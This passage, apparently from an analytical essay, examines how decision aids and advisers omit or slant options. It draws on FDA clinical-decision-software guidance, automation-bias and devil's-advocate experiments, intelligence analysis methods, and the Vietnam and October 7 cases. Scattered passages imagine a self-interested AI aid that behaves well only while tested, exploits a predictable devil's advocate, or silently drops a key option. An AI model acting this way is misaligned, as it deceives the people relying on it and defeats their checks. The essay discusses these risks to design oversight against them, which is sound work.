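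A safety test of an AI aid before deployment has the same weakness if the developer can change the aid afterward. A capable aid might also recognize the test and behave well only until it passed. Spot checks on real briefings would be harder to prepare for if neither the developer nor the aid can tell in advance which briefings the inspectors will pick.

The rules worked better when outsiders had both a reason to check the options and the information to do so. Rival airlines lost bookings when their flights were placed badly on the screen, and they knew their own schedules. DSL.sk and Weir had the code. The opponents of the Illinois dam could read the Corps's statement of purpose in a public document. An aid's developer could create similar conditions by giving the aid's logs to a competing developer or to an inspector who earns a reward for each good option they find that the aid left out.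 This wouldn't help the commander tonight, but it wouldn't take any of her time, and it would give the developer a reason to avoid leaving out good options.

### Slanted lists that nobody catches

No one can tell from these cases how often interested parties slant their lists, because cases reach the public record only when someone catches them. Suppose companies slant the ranking on 50 lists and leave a rival option off another 50. If outsiders catch 80% of the slanted rankings and 10% of the omissions, the record will contain 40 rankings and 5 omissions. A researcher who relied on it would conclude that slanted rankings are eight times as common as omissions, though the two are equally common.

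The real detection rates are unknown, but there are good reasons to expect such a gap. Three of these lists reached thousands or millions of people, so many people had a chance to notice a problem. The cases also left evidence that outsiders could examine, such as a payment, a few lines of code or an internal memo. A single evacuation briefing leaves much less evidence. If the bias comes from an AI model's training, an inspector may find no payment to trace and no 30-minute penalty in the code.

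A clean record is therefore weak evidence that a decision aid is neutral, since the browser menu had one for most of the 14 months in which it failed to appear for millions of people.

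## The FDA's rule on single recommendations and lists

Practice Fusion's alerts broke the law because of who paid for them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices as well as drugs, has addressed whether such software shows a doctor one option or several. In 2022 the FDA treated software that gave one answer more strictly than software that gave a list, arguing that people accept a single answer too readily. In January 2026 it relaxed the rule and removed that argument.

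### Four criteria for exempt software

Software that helps a doctor choose a treatment can legally be a medical device, and its developer may then need FDA clearance or approval to sell it. In 2016 Congress exempted some of this software in the 21st Century Cures Act. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document for developers, explains the four criteria that exempt software must meet:

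1. It does not acquire, process or analyze medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for those recommendations, so that he or she doesn't rely primarily on them.

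Software that fails any one of these criteria is a device. Criteria 1 and 2 limit the data the software uses. Under Criterion 3 the software may advise the doctor but not decide for her, and under Criterion 4 she must be able to check the advice. If the same law covered the commander's aid, an output of only "take the north road" would probably fail both Criteria 3 and 4.

### From lists to single answers

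The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022) interpreted Criterion 3 as excluding software that gives a "specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive". Lists of options were acceptable, even if ranked. For example, software that used a cancer patient's diagnosis and biopsy result to list approved chemotherapy drugs could be exempt, but software that used the same information to pick one drug was a device. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), people often considered a single recommendation closer to a definitive diagnosis than a list was.

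The FDA replaced this guidance on January 6, 2026. The agency now says it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria. It reissued the document on January 29 with a minor correction about urgent decisions, and in September the FDA's website still listed the January text as final.

Lawyers disagree about how to describe the change. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) treats software with a single recommendation as potentially exempt. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, argue that it still fails Criterion 3 and that the FDA has chosen not to regulate it. Slides that two FDA officials presented in March support their reading. In *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, Faruq and Deoras (2026) label each tolerated example as meeting every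 criterion except Criterion 3. Developers get the same result either way for now, but Gonzalez and Newberger point out that the FDA can withdraw its tolerance.

Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* warns developers not to assume that the FDA now allows all single outputs.

### An antibiotic and a bad back

The FDA explains those limits with pairs of examples, in which a small change turns tolerated software into a device that it will regulate.

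The FDA tolerates a program that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. If the program also analyzes spectroscopy data to diagnose a bacterial infection, it fails Criterion 1 and the FDA will regulate it. Both versions give the doctor one drug, so the number of options doesn't explain why the FDA treats them differently.

Another program assigns patients with chronic low back pain to a single course of care, such as conservative management or referral to a spine surgeon. The FDA tolerates this too, because a professional will review the recommendation and has time to do so. A version for acute back pain after an injury fails Criterion 4, since the patient may need immediate treatment.

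These examples are supposed to show software with only one clinically appropriate option to recommend, but they don't explain how anyone established that. The antibiotic example gives no reason why every other antibiotic is unsuitable. The back pain example names two courses of care, but the software shows the doctor only one. The other course may be plainly wrong for some patients, but for a borderline patient the software makes a choice that a list would have left to the doctor.

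### The sentence the FDA deleted

Both versions of the guidance discuss automation bias. The table compares the passage from 2022 with the one from January 29, 2026.

| | 2022 | January 29, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where it appears | Criterion 3 | Criterion 4 |
| Errors it can cause | following bad advice; failing to act without a prompt | the same |
| Single answer or list | a single answer may make the bias more likely | no comparison |
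| Urgent decisions | urgency increases the bias | the same |
| What the footnote supports | the claim about single answers | the definition of the bias |

The 2026 text therefore no longer includes the claim that lists are safer. The FDA had made that claim twice in 2022, adding later in the same section that a doctor given one specific output may be less likely to look for more information. Although the FDA removed most of its reasoning, it still considers "level of software automation" under Criterion 4, and a specific output still fails Criterion 3 unless the new exception applies.

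### The missile experiment behind the footnote

The footnote in both versions cites a 2004 aerospace conference paper on automation bias by M. L. Cummings. Cooley complains that this is the FDA's only citation on the subject and that it predates the widespread use of smartphones. A bigger problem than the paper's age is that it did not test lists against single answers.

*The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, by Cummings and Guerlain, gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same experiment. They were helping to design controls for a US Navy missile that an operator could redirect in flight. When a new target appeared, the operator would have to choose which missile to send. Cummings and Guerlain gave 64 engineering students about an hour and a half of training, then a printed table of missiles and targets, and asked them to circle the best missile for the new target.

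Each student did this twice. In one trial, a small circle beside each of three candidate missiles showed how well that missile fitted the target, from white for a poor fit to black for the best. In the other, they saw the table without these ratings. (The 2004 paper instead describes two separate groups.) For half the students, the trial with ratings included a piece of intelligence that the computer couldn't take into account and that made its top choice wrong.

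The ratings made the students significantly faster. They didn't significantly change overall accuracy, but students made more errors when the computer's top choice was wrong than when it was right. Cummings and Guerlain concluded that the ratings might cause automation bias and left them out of the next prototype, which was to show every available missile without recommending any.

The students always saw several options, and the experiment varied whether the computer rated them. The ratings turned the table into something close to a prioritized list, a format the FDA accepts under Criterion 3, and some students apparently chose the wrong missile because they followed the ratings. If anything, the experiment is a warning about ranked lists. It can't show whether a single answer would have been worse, because no student saw only the computer's top choice.

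The experiment isn't very strong evidence even for that warning. The students whose ratings were wrong also had an extra fact to weigh, which may have made their problem harder regardless of the ratings. Cummings and Guerlain write that the accuracy results don't establish cause and effect. The experiment also didn't compare hurried students with unhurried ones, so it doesn't support the FDA's claim that urgency makes automation bias worse. The correct missile was always in the table, so the experiment didn't test the effect of leaving out the correct option.

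The FDA may still have been right in 2022. A doctor who sees two drugs has a comparison to make, which plausibly slows her down. But a regulation is evidence of what officials believed and were willing to impose on companies, not of how doctors behave. Removing the claim in 2026 doesn't show that it was false, either. The FDA cited no new research on automation bias, and its commissioner, Marty Makary, presented the revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

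The change makes a better test possible. Some developers will presumably switch from lists to single recommendations, and researchers could compare what doctors prescribe before and after, though they would need software in which little else changed at the same time.

### Software for urgent decisions

In 2022, software for time-critical decisions failed both Criterion 3 and Criterion 4. The FDA officials' slides confirm that the agency no longer considers urgency under Criterion 3 but still does under Criterion 4, which concerns independent review. A doctor in a hurry is unlikely to have time to examine the basis for a recommendation, so she can't be relied on to catch the software's mistakes.

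The National Law Review noticed that, despite this change, the FDA's January 6 text still described urgent software as failing Criterion 3 in at least one place, and suggested this was an oversight. On January 29, the FDA corrected the text by deleting a reference to time-critical decisions. Several examples still list urgent software, such as an alarm for sepsis or stroke, as failing "Criterion 3 or 4", but these programs also give a specific output.

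Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the FDA's overall approach to urgent decisions hasn't changed, and that developers still don't know which decisions count as urgent. The FDA will regulate software as a device if it predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours. It tolerates software that predicts such events at some unspecified time in the future, or that estimates the risk of dying within 90 days of a lung transplant. A developer whose software predicts events over the next week can't tell from these examples whether the FDA will regulate it.

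Software that fails Criterion 4 is regulated as a device rather than banned, so the FDA can require evidence that it is safe and effective before doctors use it. This is a sensible answer to time pressure, because the checking happens when someone has time for it. With ten minutes left, our commander can't review how the aid reached its list, and a longer list would only give her more to review. An inspector could have tested the aid months earlier, although testing protects her better against a flawed aid than against a capable one.

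### Industry's objection

The 2022 rule was unpopular with developers. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, critics often said that it forced developers to build "artificial choice" into software when clinical guidelines pointed to a single best path. Another firm, Covington, adds that developers seemed to need a list for every situation, which made it hard to follow both the FDA's interpretation and good clinical practice. Both firms write for companies that have to comply, but the objection is reasonable. If the south road is flooded, the airfield is closed, the sea is mined and the other side won't talk, the commander has only one real option to list. Adding two unworkable options would waste her time, and she might pick one of them.

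Covington reports that the FDA appeared to put great weight on the plural in the statute's word "recommendations", and that many people thought this went beyond what Congress intended. The plural is a weak basis for requiring lists, because software that gives one recommendation to each of a thousand patients still provides recommendations.

The FDA has a better argument in Criterion 4, where Congress wrote that the software must not be intended for doctors to rely on primarily. If a single answer leads doctors to rely on it that way, the format matters legally as well as medically. But this argument depends on whether a single answer has that effect, which the missile experiment didn't test.

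Software can let a doctor compare options without adding artificial choices. It could recommend one drug and list each alternative it rejected, with a reason she can check, such as an allergy. The FDA doesn't ask for this in either version of its guidance. To satisfy Criterion 4, it recommends that developers disclose the software's inputs, general method, underlying data and test results, and that the software point out missing information about the patient. It also wants recommendations to rest on inputs that "do not omit material information", but it has no matching requirement for the options the software presents.

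The 2026 guidance might even make such a line less likely, because the FDA now advises developers to avoid information overload and put the information most relevant to the decision first. This helps busy doctors, but it also gives a self-interested developer a respectable reason to put the rejected drugs on a screen that few doctors open.

Gonzalez and Newberger also advise companies, and they think the FDA has sometimes been too conservative about low-risk software. But they ask whether the agency has to some extent put innovation ahead of patient safety, since risk scores and likely diagnoses can endanger patients if nobody has properly validated the software.

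### Who decides that only one option is appropriate

Covington points out that the FDA doesn't define "clinically appropriate". The National Law Review adds that the agency doesn't explain in the guidance how it will judge whether a recommendation is the only appropriate one. In practice the developer will usually decide first, because the exception is meant to let the software reach doctors without FDA review. The FDA can object later if it learns of the decision.

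In one of the FDA's examples, software uses symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values to suggest diagnoses, and may show only one if the alternatives are "highly improbable". The software effectively determines for each patient whether that condition is met. The doctor is supposed to review the result, but she sees no alternatives when the software rates them as too unlikely to show.

Probability is also a poor guide to which diagnoses a doctor should consider. Suppose 1,000 patients have the same symptoms, and 970 have a pulled muscle while 30 have a dangerous blood clot. Software that shows only "pulled muscle" is right 97% of the time but misses all 30 clots. The FDA gives no cutoff, so a developer could treat a 3% chance as highly improbable, and the doctor couldn't tell from the screen that the developer had done so.

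A compulsory list would help with this kind of error. Suppose a flawed program's first choice is right for 80 patients in 100, and its second choice is right for another 12. A list of both would include the right answer for 92 patients instead of 80. The doctor won't always recognize it, so the second choice would help at most 12 patients. For the other 8, she would have to think of an answer that isn't on the list.

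The FDA's 2022 rule does much less against a self-interested program, because the program also chooses the alternatives. The rule set no minimum length for a list and didn't require it to be complete. It allowed ranking, so a program could list its favored drug first and a weak alternative second. Practice Fusion's alert led to a menu of treatments, so its sponsor had no need to hide the alternatives. A capable program could even fill the list with drugs that the doctor using it has refused before.

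A list must also meet Criterion 4. In one of the FDA's examples, software ranks treatments for depression but doesn't provide the full reports of the studies it relied on or identify the studies that best match the patient. The FDA classifies this software as a device. A doctor could learn from those reports that the second drug on the list is a poor choice, but would learn of a drug missing from the list only if the studies included it.

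Under the 2022 rule, a developer lost the exemption if its software left out every alternative. Since January 2026, such a developer can still avoid review if it judges the alternatives inappropriate and the FDA doesn't later disagree.

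## Experiments on assigned dissent and structured analytic techniques

A rule can make software show a doctor a second drug, but the doctor may still not choose it if nobody argues for it. Many organizations therefore assign someone to disagree. The commander in the evacuation could appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the north road, or have her staff score the evidence using a structured analytic technique. Researchers have tested both methods, but both normally start from the options she already has, so an officer could argue against the north road without mentioning a missing option such as boats.

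### The same arguments from a believer and an actor

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, doubted that an assigned dissenter has the same effect as an authentic one, who believes what he says. In the first of two experiments she and her colleagues published in 2001, people heard identical arguments from either an authentic dissenter or someone playing devil's advocate, and the researchers examined the thoughts that followed. Earlier work had found that authentic dissent leads people to consider an issue from several sides. The devil's advocate mainly prompted listeners to think of more support for the view they already held.

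If the same thing happened in the evacuation, a prepared argument against the north road could leave the commander more attached to that route, because she would answer each objection and feel that she had tested the plan.

The first experiment didn't reveal what the devil's advocate really thought. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared an authentic dissenter with three kinds of advocate: one known to believe the assigned position, one known to disbelieve it, and one whose opinion nobody knew. This time the researchers measured the number and quality of the solutions people produced, and the authentic dissenter did better than all three advocates.

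Surprisingly, this includes the advocate who believed his own case, even though he differed from the authentic dissenter mainly in having been given the role. If an officer has real doubts about the north road, the commander should probably let him speak for himself rather than appoint him devil's advocate.

Nemeth tells Schlitz in the interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending. She says the closest substitute for a true dissenter is a practice at Finchwood Capital, an investment firm. After the firm has chosen a stock, someone spends several days writing a memo on why the choice is wrong, and then has to defend the memo under questioning. This may work, but she offers no experiment on it, and it takes several days, which the commander doesn't have.

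### When a devil's advocate helps

Older research found more favorable results for using a devil's advocate. Charles Schwenk pooled the results in a 1990 meta-analysis. According to De Dreu and Weingart's (2003) summary of it, people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who weren't.

Other experiments tested dialectical inquiry, in which a group develops a rival plan from opposing assumptions and debates the two. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) found that both this method and devil's advocacy led to better decisions than ordinary discussion that continued until the group agreed. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, found the same advantage among middle managers, although group members accepted the decisions less readily. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization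 of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, found that groups using dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy made better recommendations than their own members had made on average, so the arguing itself may also have helped.

Three further experiments used other comparisons:

- Valacich and Schwenk (1995), in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, compared devil's advocacy with dialectical inquiry and with an expert-based approach that involved no conflict.
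- Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups everyone favored the same option, while others had a real minority, and some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate.
- Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, gave each member of a team a different clue to the best solution.

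The table shows why these results seem to conflict.

| Experiment | Devil's advocate compared with | Outcome measured | Which did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemeth and colleagues | authentic dissenter | number and quality of solutions | authentic dissenter |
| Schweiger and colleagues | discussion until agreement | quality of decisions | devil's advocate |
| Valacich and Schwenk | expert-based approach | alternatives considered, quality of recommendation | devil's advocate |
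| Schulz-Hardt and colleagues | real disagreement | avoiding a one-sided search for information | real disagreement |
| Waddell and colleagues | free discussion | quality of decisions | devil's advocate |

A devil's advocate did better than no organized challenge and worse than real disagreement, and those findings are compatible. Nemeth's first result is harder to reconcile with them, because an advocate who only strengthens people's starting view shouldn't improve their decisions.

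Unlike the older experiments, however, the first one measured thoughts rather than decisions. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) point out in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* that changes in how people think don't show whether they decide better. They also criticize the older experiments because a devil's advocate gives the discussion more structure as well as dissent, and the structure may be what helps. Finally, they warn that someone who reads a dissenting opinion on paper may react differently from a group that has to argue about it.

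Dissent also has drawbacks. Waddell and colleagues found more personal conflict in teams with a devil's advocate, which could make a good decision harder to carry out. According to De Dreu and Weingart, the benefit of disagreement quickly breaks down as conflict intensifies. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, by Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, reports an experiment with 25 groups in which devil's advocacy produced better assumptions than dialectical inquiry, but the groups took longer to write their plans.

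A capable aid could also exploit a devil's advocate if it can predict what the advocate will attack. If it knows that an officer will attack whatever it recommends, it can steer the commander toward the north road by recommending the south road.

### A good option that nobody prefers

Suppose the aid lists the sea route but scatters its advantages across several annexes, and a different officer reads each one. All the officers see the unfavorable forecast, but none of them sees all the advantages of going by sea. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues tested whether real disagreement helps groups find an option hidden in this way.

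The student participants had to choose one of four pilots for an airline. Candidate C was the best, with seven good points and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good points and six bad ones. But each person saw only some of these points. For C, everyone saw all three bad points and only three of the good ones. For each of the others, everyone saw all four good points and only two of the bad ones. In a pretest, 11% of people with this partial information chose C, compared with 87% of people with all the information.

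The researchers asked participants for their preferences, used the answers to form groups of three, and let the groups talk.

| Before the discussion | Groups that chose C |
|---|---|
| Every member had all the information | 19 of 19 |
| All preferred the same weaker candidate | 2 of 28 |
| They disagreed, but nobody preferred C | 12 of 46 |
| They disagreed, and one member preferred C | 26 of 42 |

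Disagreement seems to help even when everyone is wrong. Groups whose members preferred different weaker candidates found C more often (26%) than groups whose members all preferred the same one (7%), though the difference was barely statistically significant. Having a member who already preferred C helped much more, but the researchers couldn't assign that preference at random. It made no difference whether the group split two against one or three ways.

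Groups that disagreed mentioned 71% of the information, compared with 54% in groups that agreed. They also talked for about 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for groups that agreed. One group that agreed from the start mentioned none of the information and picked its favorite.

This suggests that an officer who wrongly favors the airlift may still help the commander notice the merits of the boats, if she has ten more minutes. Waddell and colleagues found that a devil's advocate improved decisions in teams whose clues were scattered among members, so assigning one may be worth trying if no one on her staff disagrees. They caution that the benefit may be smaller when the best option is harder to detect.

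Candidate C was on the list throughout, so the groups had to recognize a neglected option rather than think of a missing one.

### Experiments that counted new options

A few experiments let people add options. Dialectical inquiry seems better suited to this than devil's advocacy because, as the management researcher Richard Cosier points out, only dialectical inquiry requires someone to specify an alternative course of action. A person who has to do that may well propose an option that wasn't on the original list.

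Valacich and Schwenk nevertheless found that groups with a devil's advocate developed and considered more alternatives than groups using dialectical inquiry. Perhaps groups using dialectical inquiry just choose between the two full plans they are given, while a devil's advocate attacks a group's only plan, so the group has to look for another. Groups that communicated by computer also came up with more alternatives than groups that met in person, but they needed more rounds of voting to agree.

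People may not need an assigned dissenter to produce more options. In *The Liberating Role of Conflict in Group Creativity*, Nemeth, Personnaz and colleagues gave 52 groups of five women 20 minutes to think of ways to reduce traffic congestion around San Francisco. One woman in each group only took notes. The researchers told some groups to debate and even criticize each other's ideas, told others not to criticize, as in traditional brainstorming, and gave the rest no special instructions.

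The debating groups produced significantly more ideas than the groups without special instructions. The brainstorming groups didn't differ significantly from either. Afterward each woman privately wrote down ideas she had kept to herself and any new ones. Women told to debate listed more of both than women given no special instructions. The findings held overall in a second experiment in France.

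The commander could copy this with little effort. She can invite criticism in one sentence, then give her officers a minute after the briefing to write down any options nobody mentioned. An aid that controls only its own list can't stop an officer from writing down an option it left out, such as boats.

But a count of ideas doesn't show whether people found the one that mattered. Five new ways to load the trucks would score higher than one suggestion to use boats. Nemeth's second experiment of 2001 has the same limitation, although the researchers also rated the quality of the solutions. Researchers could test this directly by removing a good option from a list, as Fischhoff and colleagues removed branches from the fault tree, and recording how often groups with and without a dissenter suggest it.

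### How analysis of competing hypotheses works

Intelligence agencies use structured analytic techniques mainly to explain and forecast events, and less to choose courses of action. The intelligence analyst Richards Heuer developed one of the best known, the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favor evidence for what one already believes.

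Suppose an armed group near the north road has been quiet since dawn, and the commander's intelligence officer wants to know why. He would use ACH like this:

1. List the possible explanations. He thinks of three: the group has left, it is preparing an ambush, or it has moved to the south road.
2. List the relevant evidence.
3. Make a table with a column for each explanation and a row for each piece of evidence. Rate how well they fit, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent).
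4. Remove any evidence that fits every explanation equally well, because it can't help to choose between them.
5. Add up only the negative ratings in each column. The explanation with the least evidence against it is the most likely.
6. Check whether the answer depends on one or two doubtful ratings, and write down what future observations would change it.

| Evidence | Left | Ambush | Moved south |
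|---|---|---|---|
| No shots since dawn (removed) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Heavy radio traffic near the north road | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| Villagers have stopped using the road | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| A drone sees no vehicles nearby | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Total of negative ratings | −3 | −1 | −2 |

He reports the ambush hypothesis because it has the least evidence against it. If he began the morning convinced that the group had left, the table helps by making him consider the radio traffic.

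Suppose the group has in fact mined the road and is watching it from the hills. This explanation fits the radio traffic, the missing villagers and the empty road, so its total would be 0 and it would rank first. But the officer didn't think of it, so it has no column. Even if every rating in the table is reasonable, the commander will prepare for the wrong danger, perhaps by sending an armed escort that can't protect the trucks from mines.

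In step 1 of the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), the analyst is supposed to list all the explanations, but the step doesn't help him think of them. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, note that critics, including Chang and colleagues (2018), have found ACH vague on several points, such as how to select the hypotheses and rate the evidence.

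Step 5 has a different flaw. It ignores supporting evidence. An explanation with four ratings of 2 and one of −2 loses to an explanation with four ratings of 0 and one of −1, even though almost nothing supports the second.

### Fifty analysts and four tribes

Dhami and colleagues tested Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organization, who had about 14 months' experience on average. Half, chosen at random, learned ACH in a half-day session and then had to use it. The other half could work however they liked.

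Each analyst had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. The analysts knew 12 facts about the man, such as the languages he spoke, as well as how common each tribe was and how common each trait was within each tribe. The researchers could therefore calculate the right answer, which was that he most likely belonged to the Conda tribe, with a probability of 46%.

| | ACH | No assigned technique |
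|---|---|---|
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Identified all four hypotheses | 23 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Identified all 12 facts | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Used how common the tribes were | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Tested how sensitive the conclusion was | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Conclusion matched their own earlier working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

Someone picking a tribe at random would be right a quarter of the time, so neither group did well. ACH made analysts more thorough in some ways but not noticeably more accurate.

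One likely reason is that ACH has no step for base rates, or how common each possibility is to begin with. The Dengo tribe made up 45% of the population and the Acanda tribe only 5%. Even if the evidence fitted the Acanda twice as well, the man would still be 4.5 times as likely to be a Dengo as an Acanda. An analyst who looks only at the table will miss this.

The analysts also didn't follow the method closely. Only 5 of the 25 relied solely on inconsistent evidence, as step 5 requires, while 19 counted evidence on both sides. Dhami and colleagues consider counting both sides an improvement on the official rule, since it uses all the evidence. But only one of the 25 applied the ratings consistently. In the other group, the researchers could judge consistency for nine analysts, and four of them were consistent. Chang and colleagues had warned that structured techniques could reduce consistency.

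After the main task, the analysts estimated the probability of each tribe. The four figures should have added up to 100%, but they averaged 177% in the ACH group and 154% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. The ACH group was much better at judging which facts were useful, but this didn't make its estimates more accurate. Adjusting each analyst's figures afterward to add up to 100% reduced the average error by about a third, more than ACH did, and a computer can do this almost instantly.

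The task was much tidier than real intelligence work. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, point out that earlier tests of ACH used numerical evidence that people could assume was accurate, and they designed a task with less reliable evidence. Dhami and colleagues see no reason why a method that doesn't help with a tidy problem should help with a messy one, which is reasonable as far as weighing evidence goes. But ACH is also supposed to make analysts consider explanations they would otherwise ignore. Dhami and colleagues gave participants all four explanations, so their experiment couldn't show whether ACH helps people think of a missing one.

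### Other trials of ACH

The earlier trials were smaller. One, by Lehner and colleagues in 2008, had 24 participants. According to Dhami and colleagues, ACH reduced confirmation bias among participants without analytic experience but not among those with it, who had shown less bias to begin with. Whitesmith reported in 2019 that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which people saw the evidence.

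Two reports by Kretz and colleagues, in 2012 and 2013, address the missing column more directly because they counted the hypotheses that people generated. The 27 junior engineers who took part didn't consistently generate more hypotheses with ACH than with either of two other techniques. This is weak evidence against ACH, since the group was small, some people in the comparison groups already knew the method, and the other techniques weren't mainly for testing hypotheses. Counting hypotheses also has the same weakness as counting traffic ideas.

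The layout of the table may also affect confirmation bias. In *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, Dhami, Belton and colleagues ran an experiment with 161 people that compared an ACH-style table with a paragraph of text and with a table turned on its side, with hypotheses in rows instead of columns. Only the turned table reduced confirmation bias. Turning a table takes almost no effort, so agencies could try this before anyone repeats the experiment, but it won't supply a hypothesis nobody thought of.

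Dhami and colleagues suggest replacing ACH with methods that have better evidence behind them. One is to ask people how they would have judged a piece of evidence if it had pointed the other way. Another is a training game that showed players their own bias and gave them feedback, with effects that lasted at least two months. Both would help the intelligence officer weigh the radio traffic more fairly, but neither would give him a reason to think of mines.

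They also cite a report that US Army intelligence officers resisted using ACH even after training and repeated instructions. An officer in a hurry may therefore welcome an AI aid that fills in the table. A self-interested aid could then leave out the column for mines but rate everything else honestly, so the officer might check every rating and find nothing to correct.

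## Case histories of red teams and official dissenters

A devil's advocate in a laboratory study argues with strangers for about an hour, while an official dissenter may hold the role for years among colleagues who know his views and have some say over his next job. In the best-known cases, the dissenter told the decision-makers more than once, in writing, about the possibility they were neglecting, and it made little difference.

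### George Ball and the war in Vietnam

George Ball, a senior official in the US State Department, warned President Kennedy in 1961 that the proposals before him would put 300,000 American soldiers in Vietnam within five years. Kennedy replied that Ball was "just crazier than Hell". By the end of 1966, more than 300,000 were there. This episode was the extent of Ball's dissent under Kennedy, according to American Diplomacy's *Going to War in Vietnam* (2007).

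He objected much more often under Lyndon Johnson. Time's *Pentagon Papers* describes him as respectful but independent, and mentions a memo he sent Johnson on July 1, 1965. Later that month Johnson announced a large increase in troops.

James Thomson worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House until 1966. Thomson (1968), in *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, called what happened to Ball the "domestication of dissenters". Once Ball began to express doubts, his colleagues encouraged him to become the in-house devil's advocate, and they periodically asked him to speak as the war grew. This let Ball feel that he had fought for what was right, while his colleagues felt that they had given the case against the war a full hearing. Johnson reportedly greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Thomson's boss called him his "favorite dove", and Thomson admits that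 this made him feel accepted.

Ball kept a way out of the war among Johnson's options, so the problem wasn't a missing option. If Thomson is right, Ball's dissent reassured the people it was supposed to unsettle, as a list of rejected options can.

Thomson was guessing at what Ball and the others felt. He also concedes that matters might have gotten worse faster if Ball had kept quiet or left earlier. Later writers argue instead that Johnson understood the objections well enough. Francis Bator, who had advised Johnson on foreign policy, argues in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *No Good Choices* that Johnson's passion for his domestic program was the key to his decisions on Vietnam. In *Misadventure Revisited*, Betts (1983) draws on a book subtitled *The System Worked* that he wrote with Leslie Gelb. They argued that presidents heard the pessimists, had few illusions about the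 odds and carried on because they wouldn't accept defeat.

Ball's case can't settle which explanation is correct, because both fit a president who hears him out politely and then sends more troops. The explanations lead to different remedies, though. A better procedure might help if the president has stopped listening, but it won't do much if he has listened and wants something else.

### Israel's devil's advocate unit

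Egypt and Syria surprised Israel with an attack in 1973, although Israeli intelligence had seen signs it was coming. The official inquiry, the Agranat Commission, recommended a unit within military intelligence to challenge assumptions and present alternative analyses. The unit is called Ipcha Mistabra, Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is likely". By 2023 the unit had shrunk to one civilian and a few reservists, according to *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024).

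The head of the Israeli military's Devil's Advocate Unit says he warned four times in September 2023 that Hamas, which governed Gaza, would soon start a confrontation. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* relays a Channel 12 report based on his letter about the warnings. He sent notes to all the senior decision-makers in the army and the government on September 21 and 26. He also made the argument at an annual intelligence meeting on September 26 and in front of the head of military intelligence the next day. He thought Hamas felt threatened by Israel's progress toward normal relations with Saudi Arabia and by signs of recovery in the rival Palestinian Authority.

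He wrote the letter on December 3, two months after the attack, when he had a strong incentive to remember his warnings as clear. A headline cited by Hanauer and Connell quotes him as having imagined "terrorist attacks and kidnapping attempts", much less than the invasion that came. But the two notes are dated and went to many people, so an inquiry can check what they said.

Others had more specific evidence. Israel had a copy of Hamas's invasion plan, which Israeli intelligence called Jericho Wall. Shortly before the attack, a sergeant in Unit 8200, the signals intelligence unit, emailed senior officers that Hamas had practiced the plan and could carry it out. A lieutenant colonel replied to the sergeant's warnings, "It sounds imaginary to me." Sentries on the Gaza border reported seeing people with maps examining the ground by the fence and digging holes, at first once or twice a week and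 eventually almost constantly. One commander threatened a sentry with court-martial if she kept talking about "nonsense."

Israelis were also discussing the failure of 1973 at the time, because its 50th anniversary was approaching. Bar (2024) recounts in *7 October* that two weeks before the attack, the commander of Unit 8200 circulated a letter warning his unit that the error could recur. Knowing the history evidently wasn't enough to prevent another failure.

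In February 2025, the Israeli military published partial findings of its investigation into the October 7 attack. According to NPR's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025), the military had assumed that Hamas was neither interested in a large war nor preparing for one, and it concluded that Hamas had used deception to reinforce this belief. The Center for Israel Education's summary of the findings (2025) also lists a lack of critical internal review of estimates, although the military had kept a unit for that purpose for about 50 years.

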